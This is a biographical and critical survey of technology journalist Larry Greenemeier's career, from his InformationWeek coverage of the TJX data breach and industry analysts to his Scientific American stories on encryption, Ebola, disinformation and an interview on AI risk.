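# Larry Greenemeier: career and work of a technology journalist

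## His career from 1994 onward

Larry Greenemeier is an American technology journalist. He worked as a technical writer and for a small computing magazine before joining InformationWeek, a larger magazine for managers of corporate computer systems, where he reported on business computing and data security. He then spent about eleven years at the popular science magazine Scientific American, where he was associate editor for technology. After leaving, he wrote for business clients and took an editorial post at Weber Shandwick, a public relations firm.

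Few people have written about Greenemeier. The sources for his career are staff biographies a sentence or two long, his bylines, and one fuller profile on The Org, a website that publishes organization charts and staff profiles. Most of the dates before 2007, and everything after 2018, come from that profile alone. It gives the following chronology.

| Years | Study or post |
|---|---|
| 1990–1994 | Purdue University, BA in communications and professional writing |
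| From 1994 | EDS, technical writer |
| Before 1999 | Midrange Systems, news director |
| 1999–2007 | InformationWeek, senior editor and editor-at-large |
| 2002–2004 | Columbia University Graduate School of Journalism, MS in journalism |
| 2007–2018 | Scientific American, associate editor, technology |
| After Scientific American | PricewaterhouseCoopers and the Economist Intelligence Unit, freelance writer |
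| Years unclear | Weber Shandwick, account director and senior editor; vice president and managing editor |

The profile has no named author. Its double job titles ("Senior Editor/Editor-at-Large") look like lines from a résumé, and the prose, which calls him "they" throughout, reads as if software had joined them together. If so, the information probably came from Greenemeier himself, who would know where he worked and when. But people also round dates and pick their best title on a résumé, and copying can add mistakes. Readers can check at least the two long magazine jobs against his bylines.

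### Technical writing and Midrange Systems

Technical writing, which involves producing manuals and other documentation, is a natural first job for someone with a degree in professional writing. Electronic Data Systems (EDS) was a Texas company that ran computer systems for businesses and governments. Neither Purdue nor EDS has publicly confirmed this part of the story, and The Org does not list the date he left EDS.

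According to the same source, his first job in journalism was at Midrange Systems, a trade magazine for people who worked with the AS/400, a business computer that IBM sold to companies that didn't need a mainframe. ESJ's *Breaking Through* (1999), an editorial that evidently first ran in Midrange Systems, shows the kind of subject the magazine covered. Its writer had flown to Rochester, Minnesota, in January to hear IBM's plans for the next AS/400 models. The magazine had also surveyed its readers in July 1998 about which release of the system they were running. About 21 percent had V4R2, 15 percent had V4R1, and 30 percent were still on V3R6 or something older.

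The writer traveled with the magazine's news editor, Dennis Callaghan, and there is no mention of Greenemeier in the editorial. He may already have left for InformationWeek, or the magazine may have had both a news director and a news editor. The Org is still the only source for his time at the magazine.

### InformationWeek and Columbia

In 1999 he moved from a magazine about one computer to InformationWeek, which covered all of corporate computing. From this point, other sources begin to support the profile. According to *Larry Greenemeier*, the World Science Festival's short participant biography, he covered information technology security for InformationWeek before he went to Scientific American. The biography gives no years, so it supports the order of the two jobs but not their dates.

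Greenemeier's InformationWeek story *The TJX Effect*, on the theft of customer records from the retail group that owns T.J. Maxx, is dated August 11, 2007. A reader forwarded it to Dataloss, a mailing list about data breaches, two days later, so the date does not depend on the magazine's archive. If The Org is right that he left InformationWeek and joined Scientific American in the same year, he changed jobs in the last four and a half months of 2007. No similar evidence supports 1999 as the year he started at InformationWeek.

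Greenemeier studied for his MS in journalism from 2002 to 2004 while on the magazine's staff throughout, which suggests that he studied part-time. He had been a working journalist for at least three years before he began to study journalism formally. The Org is again the only source.

### Scientific American

Scientific American's one-sentence staff biography of Greenemeier calls him the magazine's associate editor of technology and lists biotech, computers, military technology, nanotechnology and robots among his subjects. The magazine also called him its "technology editor" in the blurb for a conversation about self-driving cars with Ken Washington, then a vice president at Ford. It lists nearly two dozen items under his name for roughly the first seven months of 2018.

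Those items are also the best check on the year he left. One of them also appeared at PBS News, which for years reprinted his Scientific American articles and credited the magazine beside his name. The PBS author page, *Larry Greenemeier, Scientific American*, includes a story about a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of false news on Twitter, dated March 9 with no year. Scientific American ran its version under the headline "You Can't Handle the Truth—at Least on Twitter" and lists it just above a story on Russia's new nuclear weapons and just below one on the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in Arizona, which happened in March 2018. So the PBS reprint is from 2018, and Greenemeier was still writing for the magazine that spring.

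He was still there in the summer of 2018. The same list includes a story about satellite images of North Korean missile sites, published in early July, the week Secretary of State Michael Pompeo was due in the country for talks. Four newer stories follow it, which is consistent with The Org's date of 2018.

Greenemeier's start date at *Scientific American* is harder to establish. Two of his stories in the magazine's archive, *Stories by Larry Greenemeier*, are dated June and August 2013. PBS News's list of reprints includes an earlier one, dated July 12, that explains how people break into voicemail. He wrote it as the phone-hacking scandal closed Rupert Murdoch's *News of the World* in July 2011. These dates are consistent with a start in late 2007, and his August 2007 *InformationWeek* byline rules out a much earlier one.

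### The book chapter

While at Scientific American, he also wrote a chapter, "Managing Green Intellectual Property", for the business book *Intellectual Property Strategies for the 21st Century Corporation*, according to his World Science Festival biography. The biography calls the book "recently released", so it must date from about 2011, when the book came out. Ladas & Parry, a law firm that specializes in intellectual property, announced that John Wiley published the book on May 6 of that year. The editors, Lanning Bryer, Scott Lebson and Matthew Asbell, all came from the firm's New York office. Columbia's law library catalog lists the same editors and gives the subtitle as *A Shift in Strategic and Financial Management*.

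Greenemeier's chapter is the fifteenth of seventeen and, at eight pages, the shortest. "Green" intellectual property here means mainly patents on environmental technology. The chapter opens with a section on a "fast track" for such patents, probably the pilot program that the US Patent and Trademark Office began in December 2009 to examine green inventions ahead of their turn. Later sections cover what a patent is worth and whether to apply for one. The last section before the conclusion is about an "old guard", presumably established companies, that has begun to feel "the winds of change". The contents list doesn't name authors for individual chapters, so the attribution to Greenemeier is based on the festival's biography.

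Ladas & Parry said the intended readers were executives and corporate lawyers, an audience much more like his former readers at InformationWeek than his readers at Scientific American.

### After 2018

From here on, The Org is the only source. It lists him as a freelance writer for PricewaterhouseCoopers, the accounting and consulting firm, and for the Economist Intelligence Unit, the research arm of the company that publishes *The Economist*. It gives no dates or titles for this work.

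The profile then places him at Weber Shandwick in two roles: account director and senior editor for "integrated media strategy", and vice president and managing editor. An account director manages an agency's work for particular clients. The profile ends with two unlabelled dates, "September, 2021 - present" and "August, 2018". He most likely joined Weber Shandwick in August 2018, weeks after his last stories for Scientific American, and became managing editor in September 2021. If so, his freelance work either overlapped with one of the two jobs or was very brief. Alternatively, he may have started freelancing in August 2018 and joined the firm only in 2021.

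The profile is undated, so the word "present" doesn't establish whether he still works there. If The Org is correct, he was managing editor at some time after September 2021. No signed article by him from after the summer of 2018 has been found.

### Three kinds of employer

Editors at trade magazines, popular science magazines and communications firms differ in whom they write for, who pays them and how much freedom they have. InformationWeek's readers chose technology for their employers. *James Connolly*, Network Computing's biography of an InformationWeek executive managing editor, describes a career spent mostly on "the information needs of IT decision-makers in large organizations". Computer companies will pay a good deal to reach such people. A Microsoft advertisement for System Center software in the August 2007 issue of CIO Insight, another magazine for technology managers, still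 has its production note attached. The note lists InformationWeek and four other titles, evidently the magazines in which the advertisement was to run. Greenemeier's TJX story appeared that same month. Advertisers do not get to approve a trade reporter's copy, but many of the companies the reporter covers also pay for the magazine.

*Credibility Of Analysts*, an undated InformationWeek story by Greenemeier and his colleague Paul McDougall, examined whether technology vendors influence the analysts who publish research on the industry. The answer in its summary line was "You bet," with the qualification that the extent of the influence depends on whom one asks.

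Scientific American's readers are mostly people who are interested in science and aren't deciding what to buy. Subscriptions and a wider mix of advertisers fund the magazine, so a technology reporter there depends less on the companies in the stories. Its ownership by Springer Nature is a more delicate matter, because the company publishes research journals, including *Nature*, and the magazine's writers regularly report on papers from such journals. While Mariette DiChristina was editor in chief, she was also executive vice president for magazines at Springer Nature, according to Scientific American.

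USC Annenberg's *Andy Polansky*, a biography of the man who ran Weber Shandwick from 2012 to 2019, places the firm among the marketing and public relations businesses of Interpublic Group, its parent company at the time. Georgetown University's *Laura Wilson* describes the work of a senior vice president at the firm, who plans and runs communications campaigns on social and digital platforms and has built social media programs over her career for organizations including the US Army, Hilton and Siemens. A managing editor at a communications firm may commission and edit much as a magazine editor does, and may hold the facts to the same standard, but the client pays for the work, chooses the subject and has final approval. Agencies also tend to publish such work under the client's name, which may be why Greenemeier's bylines stop when they do.

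## Reporting on business computing and security at InformationWeek

At InformationWeek, Greenemeier wrote about buying and securing business computer systems. *The TJX Effect*, his August 2007 report on the data theft at the retailer TJX, is the easiest of these stories to check because investigators and prosecutors later published their findings. An anonymous source had told him that the thieves got in through job-application kiosks in TJX's stores, but the official findings point to a different way in.

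### Vendors' promises and analysts' advice

An earlier story covered utility computing, in which a company could assign servers, storage and network capacity to whichever task needed them, much as it draws electricity. Greenemeier called the idea "much-hyped" in his opening, which MBA Depot reproduces in its directory entry for the article, *Utility Computing Meets Real Life*. Hewlett-Packard, IBM and Sun Microsystems had promoted utility computing for years and, by the time he wrote, were beginning to sell pieces of it. Some customers were starting to test whether it worked as promised.

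In "Credibility Of Analysts", InformationWeek's cover story of February 6, 2006, Greenemeier and Paul McDougall asked how independent research firms such as Gartner, Forrester and IDC were. These firms sell advice to technology buyers, but they also earn millions from the companies whose products they assess.

In one of Greenemeier and McDougall's examples, Microsoft had paid for a 47-page paper by the firm Security Innovation, which disclosed the funding at the bottom of page 6. In another, Wyse Technology, which sold thin clients (simple terminals that rely on a central server), had sponsored an IDC report. IDC found that hardware and software cost 40 percent less for thin clients than for PCs. Wyse was an IDC client, and an IDC analyst had appeared in its promotional video.

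The reporters had less evidence for "pay-for-play", the charge that small companies are more likely to get coverage if they are paying clients. They called the complaints "hard-to-prove". Gartner's chief executive, Gene Hall, told them that independence was "not an issue at all".

*More reactions to the Information Week Credibility of Analysts article* (2006) summarized comments by the security analyst Mike Rothman, who objected that the reporters had not substantiated the pay-for-play claim and had relied on old rumors. He also saw nothing wrong with analysts appearing in vendors' webcasts, as long as they didn't simply praise the product. In *Meta Gartner* (2006), the software developer Tim Bray called the story "fairly hard-edged" and noted that Jonathan Schwartz, an executive at Sun, had pointed to it while suggesting that research firms disclose revenues as financial analysts do.

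Several readers asked the same question about the magazine's own advertisers. Its new editor in chief, Rob Preston, replied in InformationWeek's *Down To Business* that the magazine's journalists had no part in selling advertisements and that most of its editors couldn't even name the advertisers. The Yankee Group, by contrast, told applicants for analyst jobs that they would join sales calls. Both kinds of business still depended on technology companies for money. On pay-for-play, Preston said that startups had firsthand experience of conflicts of interest but were afraid to speak publicly, so readers had to rely on the magazine's word.

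Greenemeier returned to the subject that May with an article on independent analysts who were using blogs to challenge the large firms. In *IT Analysts Duke It Out In Cyberspace. So Why Should You Care?*, an InformationWeek commentary, LaPlante (2006) highlighted Greenemeier's finding that many vendors would not go ahead with a new product before consulting one of the big research firms. LaPlante wrote that the February story had caused "an absolute furor" among analysts.

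### The TJX breach and its cost

TJX, which owned T.J. Maxx, Marshalls and several other discount chains, discovered in December 2006 that intruders had been in its computer network, and it announced the breach the following month. Greenemeier put the theft at more than 45 million customer records and called it the largest breach of customer data in US history. Later estimates were higher, including the figure of 94 million payment cards in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Annual Report to Parliament 2007 on the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act*.

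The cost grew even more. Greenemeier reported that TJX had spent more than $20 million on investigating the breach, notifying customers and hiring lawyers, and that it could owe "millions more in damages" if it lost in court. RetailWire's *Lessons from TJX Security Breach* later reported that the company had set aside about $250 million. The costs included a settlement of up to $40.9 million with banks that had issued Visa cards, according to American Banker. The later totals don't contradict Greenemeier's figure, which was for money already spent, but a manager reading the article in August 2007 could easily have underestimated what a breach on this scale might cost.

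The article is better on how customers reacted. Greenemeier cited a survey of 1,200 debit card holders in which three out of four said they would stop shopping at a store that had suffered a data breach. Yet TJX's first-quarter sales rose about 6 percent from the year before, to $4.1 billion, and its net income fell by less than 2 percent. He suggested that reports of limited fraud might be helping the company. The US Government Accountability Office had studied 24 breaches and found evidence of resulting fraud in only four. Greenemeier also presented the case for more concern, citing a PayPal executive who pointed out that someone who steals data, unlike someone who finds a lost disk, means to make money from it.

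### The source who blamed the kiosks

InformationWeek's page for the article has only the last part of the text, and the mailing-list copy has only the opening. The passage about the kiosks comes from quotations, first in Slashdot's *TJX Security Breach Described* (2007) and then, at greater length, in Darknet's *TJX (T.J. Maxx and Marshall’s) Largest Breach of Customer Data in U.S* (2007).

Greenemeier wrote that "poorly secured in-store computer kiosks are at least partly to blame". His details came from one person "familiar with the investigation" who had asked for anonymity. People used the kiosks to apply for jobs at TJX. According to the source, the machines had direct access to the company's network, with no firewall to protect them. The thieves opened the backs of the kiosks and plugged USB drives into ports meant for mice and printers. A utility program on the drives let them control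 the kiosks and use them as remote terminals on TJX's network. The firewalls on the main network were not set to stop malicious traffic from the kiosks. The source said that TJX should have kept the kiosks off the corporate network and disabled the USB ports.

Directly after this, Greenemeier mentioned that TJX had acknowledged in a March filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission that it had found "suspicious software" on its systems. The filing's placement in the article makes it seem to support the source's account more than it does, because intruders who copy card data for months are likely to leave software behind however they got in.

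Kiosks had also come up in Dark Reading's *Hacking the Real TJX Story*, an undated piece that probably ran in early 2007. Its writer, Kelly Jackson Higgins, had a tip from someone who had heard the story from a person with knowledge of the breach. The tipster said the thieves had posed as job applicants and attached "some sort of hardware taps" to the kiosks. TJX didn't return her calls, and she told readers she had no confirmation. A security consultant she spoke to wondered how the thieves would have got the data out.

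That gives Greenemeier's source less support than it seems to, because the two versions differ on the method and both could have started with the same person or rumor. WireSpring's *Improving kiosk security PCI PABP and 4 lessons from the TJX fiasco* treated InformationWeek's version as the most "hard-to-believe" of those in circulation, because it would mean TJX had left out such a basic protection. But WireSpring sold kiosk software, so it wasn't neutral, and companies do make basic mistakes.

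### The wireless network in Miami

Greenemeier also told readers about a competing account by Joe Pereira of The Wall Street Journal, who had reported in May 2007 that the thieves got in over a store's Wi-Fi. According to SC Magazine's summary of the story, *Report TJX breach began in Minnesota Marshalls parking lot*, they sat outside a Marshalls in St. Paul with a laptop and a "telescope-shaped antenna" and decoded data passing between the store's scanners, cash registers and computers. The store relied on Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), an early form of Wi-Fi encryption that security experts had known how to crack since about 2001.

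Greenemeier described this as "a separate entry point", which allowed both accounts to be true. That was reasonable at the time. In *TJX Intruders Sought Any Wireless Port In A Storm*, a column for the trade magazine eWeek, Schuman (2007) had accepted that the break-in began with a wireless hole but warned against using it to explain the whole breach. Schuman thought TJX had many weaknesses and the attackers had several backup plans.

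The first official findings came on September 25, about six weeks after Greenemeier's article. TJX also owned stores in Canada, and the federal and Alberta privacy commissioners had investigated it together. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Report of an Investigation into the Security, Collection and Retention of Personal Information* (2007) records TJX's view that the intruder first got in through the wireless networks of two US stores. TJX said this "may have" happened outside two stores in Miami. The report doesn't mention kiosks.

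This was TJX's own account, and it was hedged. eWeek complained that the findings didn't explain how the breach happened. The federal commissioner, Jennifer Stoddart, was less cautious in describing the crime to CBS News as "penetrating the network from without the stores". TJX had little apparent reason to invent the wireless explanation to hide the kiosks, since weak Wi-Fi was also embarrassing.

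The criminal cases provided much stronger evidence. On August 5, 2008, US prosecutors announced charges against eleven people over thefts from TJX and other retailers. The Department of Justice's *Retail Hacking Ring Charged for Stealing and Distributing Credit and Debit Card Numbers* (2008) named Albert Gonzalez of Miami as a central figure. The group went "wardriving", which means driving around with a laptop in search of vulnerable wireless networks. Once inside a network, they installed "sniffers", programs that capture data as it passes.

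The blog post *TJX Update Boston Indictments* (2008) gave the dates in the charges. On July 12 and 18, 2005, Christopher Scott used the wireless network at Marshalls in Miami to reach TJX's servers in Framingham, Massachusetts. Scott returned in September to collect data. In May 2006 he set up a private connection between a TJX server and one that Gonzalez had obtained, and over the next few days the group installed a new sniffer. TJX had told the Canadian commissioners that the intrusions occurred in the same periods, July and September 2005 and then from mid-May 2006.

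Scott and Gonzalez both pleaded guilty. In the Department of Justice's *TJX Data Theft Conspirator Sentenced* (2010), prosecutors said that Scott's expertise was hacking wireless networks and that he had broken into Marshalls this way from parking lots or nearby rooms. A judge sentenced him to seven years in prison. Gonzalez admitted 19 counts in the Boston case, and the Department of Justice's *International Hacker Pleads Guilty for Massive Hacks of U.S. Retail Networks* also lists wardriving among the techniques.

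The pleas are strong public evidence that the intruders entered through wireless networks in Miami. Pereira reported the method correctly but apparently named the wrong city. No public confirmation of the kiosk account has turned up, and it does not appear in the official findings or the announcements of the charges and pleas. The source's statement that the people who used the USB drives "started the breach" conflicts with the criminal cases. Greenemeier's own claim that the kiosks were "at least partly to blame" is harder to rule out, since someone could have tampered with them as well. Investigators may also have noticed the unprotected kiosks while checking TJX's security, and the source may have mistaken that weakness for the cause of the breach.

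Greenemeier should have treated the claim more cautiously. He disclosed that it came from one anonymous person, but he introduced it with "InformationWeek has learned", which presents it as a finding. He and McDougall had been more careful with the complaints about pay-for-play. Darknet repeated the kiosk story on September 28, three days after the Canadian findings, and criticized TJX for negligence in setting up the machines.

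### Keeping less data

Greenemeier ended with a lesson that applied however the thieves got in. "Thieves can't steal sensitive customer data if retailers aren't storing it," he wrote. Dave Hogan of the National Retail Federation had told him that a store could settle disputes and returns without keeping card numbers, using only the store and register numbers, the time of the sale and an authorization number. Retailers had an interest in saying so, because they were in a dispute with the card companies over who should pay for security. But the Canadian commissioners, who had no stake in that dispute, drew much the same lesson. They found that TJX had kept some records too long and had collected driver's license numbers it did not need. Intruders who first broke in in July 2005 could see details of Canadian card purchases going back to the end of 2002.

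He got one detail of the storage rules wrong. He wrote that TJX had kept card numbers, expiration dates and verification codes, "all of which are prohibited by PCI", the card industry's security standard. As a Slashdot reader pointed out, the standard allowed stores to keep card numbers and expiration dates if they protected them. It banned stores from keeping the codes, PINs and the full contents of the magnetic stripe.

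The lesson has a limit that became clear only with the indictments. Sniffers capture card numbers in transit, so the group could have stolen them from a retailer that stored none. Protection against that depends on encryption and on keeping intruders off the network, and at TJX the wireless upgrade was partly a question of money. In a November 2005 email disclosed in the banks' lawsuit and quoted by American Banker, the company's chief information officer, Paul Butka, proposed deferring some of the spending on stronger Wi-Fi encryption, provided his colleagues first agreed that the risks were "small or negligible". Scott had already been inside the network that July, and the group installed the new sniffer six months after the email.

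## Eleven years of technology coverage at Scientific American

Most of Greenemeier's readers at Scientific American had no corporate computer systems to buy or protect, and he wrote for them about far more than computers. In January 2013 the magazine's staff page already listed the five subjects in his current biography, from biotech to robots, but he also covered others. In December 2008 Scientific American published his stories on the coldest town on Earth, the fate of the Rockefeller Center Christmas tree and whether people could make biodiesel from human fat, which was technically possible but illegal.

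Besides news stories, he wrote explainers, such as a "Fact or Fiction?" article on the five-second rule for dropped food, and a gadget guide for the 2016 holidays. His edited interviews included a two-part conversation with the film director James Cameron about diving 11 kilometers to the bottom of the Challenger Deep. Half of the 24 entries that Scientific American lists under his name for the summer and early fall of 2014 are short podcasts.

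The archive suggests that he produced roughly 1,400 entries. It has 24 entries to a page, and the fiftieth page, which covers July 2008, is full, so he had at least 1,200 entries in the ten years to the summer of 2018, or about 120 a year. He had probably been at the magazine for about eight months before July 2008. At 24 entries a month, roughly his pace that year, those months would add about 200 more. The number of separate stories is lower because some subjects appear twice. A robot dragonfly, for example, has its own entry in July 2008 and another in that week's news roundup.

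By 2016 he was publishing much less often. In December 2008 he filled a page of the archive in about a month, but the page ending in May 2016 covers more than six months. He was probably writing fewer short posts and more long articles.

Security remained a large part of his work. At least nine of the 24 entries on that later page of the Scientific American archive are about hacking, encryption or data held for ransom. In August 2009 he returned to a subject he had covered earlier, reporting that prosecutors had indicted three people over what his headline called the country's "largest financial info heist". One of the three was evidently Albert Gonzalez, the central figure in the TJX thefts, who already faced charges from 2008.

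Five stories from 2013 to 2018 show how he adapted his reporting for general readers. Unlike his account of the TJX kiosks, none of them depends on an anonymous source. None carries a correction online, and no published criticism of them has turned up, but each has weaknesses.

### Encrypted e-mail after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor, about PRISM, a program the agency used to collect data from internet companies. On August 8 the Texas e-mail provider Lavabit shut down. Its owner, Ladar Levison, wrote that he could not share what had happened over the previous six weeks. Another company, Silent Circle, then closed its encrypted e-mail service. Greenemeier covered both closures the next day in a Scientific American blog post, *Secure E-mail Services Shuttered over Fears of Government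 PRISM Reprisals*.

He worked mainly from the companies' websites and found a contradiction on Silent Circle's. In its closing note, the company said its exposure to customer data had been "nil", but in its FAQ it said that if it managed a customer's encryption keys, it could give that customer's messages to law enforcement when the law required it. Greenemeier presented the two statements together. He had been equally suspicious of technology vendors at InformationWeek, and here his suspicion helped people who had trusted the service with their privacy.

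He was less careful about Lavabit. He wrote that the company had "secured Snowden's electronic communications", whereas Human Rights Watch (2013) said only that Snowden "was reported to have been a customer". The headline attributed Lavabit's closure to PRISM, although Levison was not free to say what the government had asked for. Greenemeier also wrote that Silent Circle closed its e-mail service on August 9, but *Silent Circle follows Lavabit in shuttering encrypted e-mail*, a CNET report that the magazine also carried, dated the closure to August 8, within hours of Lavabit's.

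Greenemeier also had to explain encryption to general readers, and he got part of it wrong. Secure Sockets Layer (SSL) protects a message on its way from the user's computer to the e-mail provider. He described its private key as "known only to a message's recipient", but the provider's server holds that key. The error mattered because anyone with the provider's key may be able to read the traffic of all its customers. Court papers unsealed that October showed that the FBI had demanded Lavabit's key.

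### Why protective gear failed against Ebola

In October 2014 a hospital worker in Madrid became the first person known to have caught Ebola outside Africa. More than 200 health workers had already died in west Africa. Greenemeier examined why health workers were still getting infected in his Scientific American article *Ebola Spread Shows Flaws in Protective Gear and Procedures*.

He answered that training and procedures mattered as well as equipment. The Madrid worker told Spanish media that she might have touched her face with a gloved hand while taking off her protective gear. A spokesman for Doctors Without Borders said the staff of its Ebola centers in west Africa had kits that cost about $90 and included an apron, goggles, boots and a respirator mask. Other facilities had much less. The organization surveyed 104 of them around Monrovia, Liberia, and found that many were not using basics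 such as gloves, masks and disinfectant.

The only interviewee he quoted by name was Brad Smith, vice president of the company that had cleaned a patient's apartment in Dallas. Smith said the cleaners wore three layers of gloves so that their hands stayed covered as they undressed in stages. An infection-control specialist might have questioned whether hospitals should do the same. Three weeks later the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended that health workers wear two gloves on each hand and discouraged three or more, which make the hands clumsier, as the magazine reported in *Ebola Outbreak Prompts Changes in Protective Equipment*.

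His main point held up well. On October 20, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tightened its guidance, calling for no exposed skin, repeated practice in putting on and removing protective gear, and a trained observer to watch workers do it, according to Scientific American's *Hospitals Need Time, Training to Get Ready for Ebola*.

TheBlaze's *The Texas Nurse Who Contracted Ebola Was Wearing a Protective Suit* (2014) went beyond what Greenemeier had written about transmission. It cited him on infected body fluids, then gave the example of a patient who sneezes on a tabletop that someone else later touches. Greenemeier had not used that example, and had reported the WHO's view that the risk from contaminated surfaces was low. He had mentioned mucus when discussing droplets that land directly on another person, and the WHO knew of no study that had documented infection in that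 way.

### Russia's interference in the 2016 election

In December 2016 President Obama promised to respond to Russia's interference in the presidential election. For Scientific American's *How the U.S. Could Retaliate against Russia’s Information War*, Greenemeier asked three security specialists what the response might be. Chris Bronk of the University of Houston suggested propaganda to turn Vladimir Putin and his circle of oligarchs against each other. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic & International Studies, a Washington research institute, wanted the government to expose Russian distortions and answer them. O. Sami Saydjari, a former Defense Department expert, favored better education so that people could recognize disinformation themselves.

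Greenemeier's security background shows most in his explanation of why identifying an attacker takes so long. Hackers can hide their tracks, and investigators need access to the affected machines. Saydjari told him that intelligence agencies have an advantage over private investigators because they can check digital clues against information from human sources.

Lewis also predicted that the White House would choose measures that Donald Trump could not easily reverse, such as sanctions, which Trump would have to sign an order to lift. On December 29 Obama imposed new sanctions and expelled 35 Russian diplomats.

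None of the three experts argued against retaliating, and the article doesn't cover how Russia might respond, so a reader could learn the options without learning much about their risks.

### Terrorist videos on social media

Greenemeier did more reporting for Scientific American's *When Hatred Goes Viral* (2017) than for any of the other four articles. He wanted to know why terrorist groups' recruiting videos were still on the big social media sites and whether software could find them. YouTube had announced in 2010 that it had removed hundreds of videos of Anwar al-Awlaki, an al Qaeda recruiter. In February 2017 the Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit that monitors terrorist groups, still counted 71,400 videos on YouTube containing some of his rhetoric.

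The companies already used a Microsoft program, PhotoDNA, to recognize still images they might want to remove. Hany Farid, a Dartmouth computer scientist who had helped develop it, was now working on eGLYPH, a version for video. Video contains 24 or 30 images per second, too many to analyze one by one. eGLYPH therefore looks for significant changes between frames, such as a new person appearing, and discards most of the repetition. It reduces the rest to a short signature, called a hash, and compares this with the hashes of known terrorist videos. When two match, the site can take the new clip down or have a person review it.

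The Counter Extremism Project offered the companies eGLYPH and its database for free. The companies declined and announced a shared database of their own. When Greenemeier asked for interviews, they referred him to a press release and other published material. He suggested that they didn't want to depend on someone else's judgment of what counts as terrorism. He also reported that the method's main limitation is live broadcasts, which have no matching hash. Farid did not expect anyone to solve that problem at internet scale within ten years.

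With the companies mostly silent, much of the case against them came from Farid, two officials of the Counter Extremism Project and a lawyer who was suing them. Greenemeier included a researcher who said the companies had faced a "learning curve", but he quoted no one from a free-speech group. He described the companies' objections, including those about free expression, as "excuses".

The Counter Extremism Project posted a summary of the article that ends with the group's free offer and omits the companies' refusal. Digital Trends (2018) reported that the companies' database held more than 40,000 hashes by January 2018, so the companies had evidently accepted Farid's basic method, if not his software.

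### False news on Twitter

In March 2018 Greenemeier reported on *The spread of true and false news online*, a study by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They traced how claims investigated by six fact-checking sites had spread on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. They analyzed the spread in cascades. A cascade is one original tweet and the unbroken chain of retweets that follows from it, so if ten people independently tweet the same claim, they start ten cascades. The data covered about 126,000 cascades and 3 million people.

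False claims were 70 percent more likely to be retweeted than true ones, even after the researchers accounted for differences such as how many followers the original tweeter had. True claims took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Automated accounts spread both kinds equally, so the researchers concluded that people were responsible for the difference.

Greenemeier's Scientific American article *You Can't Handle the Truth* includes the 70 percent figure and the finding about automated accounts. He disclosed that Twitter helped fund the lab where two of the researchers worked. He also interviewed two outside scholars, who pointed out that Facebook was a bigger source of news than Twitter and shared much less data.

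He made two mistakes with the numbers. He described the 126,000 cascades as "news stories". The paper's abstract also calls them stories, but there were only about 2,400 separate stories, according to Science News. He also wrote that political news spread "more than three times faster" than news on other subjects. The paper compared only false stories, and found that false political news reached 20,000 people nearly three times faster than other false news reached 10,000.

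*I Shared Fake News About a Fake-News Study* (Engber, 2022) reports that more than 500 news outlets had mentioned the study by 2022. Later work has made its results look less dramatic. Juul and Ugander reanalyzed the data in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021) and found that true and false news spread in much the same way when they compared cascades of equal size. The main difference was that false news was more "infectious", so its cascades grew bigger. That fits the 70 percent figure but weakens the idea that false news spreads in a different way.

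Kauk, Kreysa and Schweinberger (2025), in *Large-scale analysis of fact-checked stories on Twitter reveals graded effects of ambiguity*, studied how often 123 stories resurfaced rather than how fast they spread. Ambiguous stories resurfaced more reliably than plainly false ones. They also noted that fact-checkers choose which claims to examine, so those claims may not be typical of what people share. This problem also applies to the MIT study, but Greenemeier did not raise it.

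### Reprints at PBS NewsHour and Live Science

The claim that false news travels "6 times faster" comes from the headline PBS NewsHour put on its reprint of Greenemeier's article. The original article doesn't include the figure. The headline also turned a result about reaching 1,500 people into a general statement about speed.

PBS NewsHour lists twelve of his stories, often retitled for a broader audience. For example, "Pentagon Paying Techies to Think Like Terrorists" became "New Pentagon program will pay tech inventors to think like terrorists". Most are about technology, though one explains how cellphone signals might cause cancer.

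Live Science, a popular science website, lists six more of his stories. It retitled "GPS and the World's First 'Space War'", his article on satellite navigation in the 1991 Gulf War, "How GPS Has Changed Warfare Since the First Space War". The six also include stories on overeating and memory loss and on people who can hear their own eyeballs move. Together the two outlets list 18 of his stories, a little over 1 percent of his estimated output.

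## Stories on artificial intelligence, robots and weapons

PBS NewsHour's reprints include an edited interview with Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who was then chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us* (2016), Etzioni argued that human-level AI was decades away and that talk of machines destroying humanity distracted from more immediate problems. Of the Greenemeier stories found, this one deals most directly with whether AI is dangerous, though nearly all the opinions in it are Etzioni's.

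### The Etzioni interview

Greenemeier contributed a four-paragraph introduction and 13 questions. In the introduction he attributed the main claim to Etzioni, who thought AI had a long way to go before anyone should worry about handing the world over to it. He also explained that Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen had set up the institute partly to counter the idea that AI could menace the human race, so readers knew that Etzioni's employer had a position on the question.

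The headline and the summary line under it present Etzioni's view as fact, without attribution. Both are poor evidence of what Greenemeier thought, because editors often write them. PBS NewsHour went a little further with its headline, "Here's why artificial intelligence isn't out to get us".

Most of Greenemeier's questions were about what the technology could do, and only one was about catastrophe. He asked why so many "well-respected scientists and engineers" warned that AI was out to get us, which gave those people some credit but invited Etzioni to discuss their motives instead of their arguments. Etzioni joked that Stephen Hawking must get bored with black holes. He then conceded more than the headline suggests, saying it was "absolutely" possible that AI could doom humanity over a thousand years or an indefinite future, but he didn't want that discussion to crowd out jobs and weapons.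 The next question was about self-driving cars, though the transcript is edited, so Greenemeier may have followed up and cut the exchange.

### The science test and the poll

Etzioni based his case partly on the limits of deep learning, in which a program learns to recognize patterns from many examples. He called it "unbeatable" when there was enough labeled data. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol that March, had learned from 30 million positions. A student preparing for an exam has far fewer examples to learn from, and no program could read a chapter of a book and answer questions about it, as a 10-year-old can.

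To measure the gap, the institute offered a $50,000 prize in 2015 for software that could take an eighth-grade science test. More than 780 teams worked on it for several months, and none scored above 60 percent, even though the contest used only the test's multiple-choice questions.

Greenemeier asked how the best programs had got as far as they did. Etzioni gave the example of a question asking whether a plastic spoon, a wooden fork or an iron bat conducts electricity best. A program can search a large collection of documents, find that "iron" appears near "conductivity" much more often than "plastic" does, and choose the bat without any idea of what electricity is. This was good evidence about the programs of 2016, but it didn't show how quickly they would improve.

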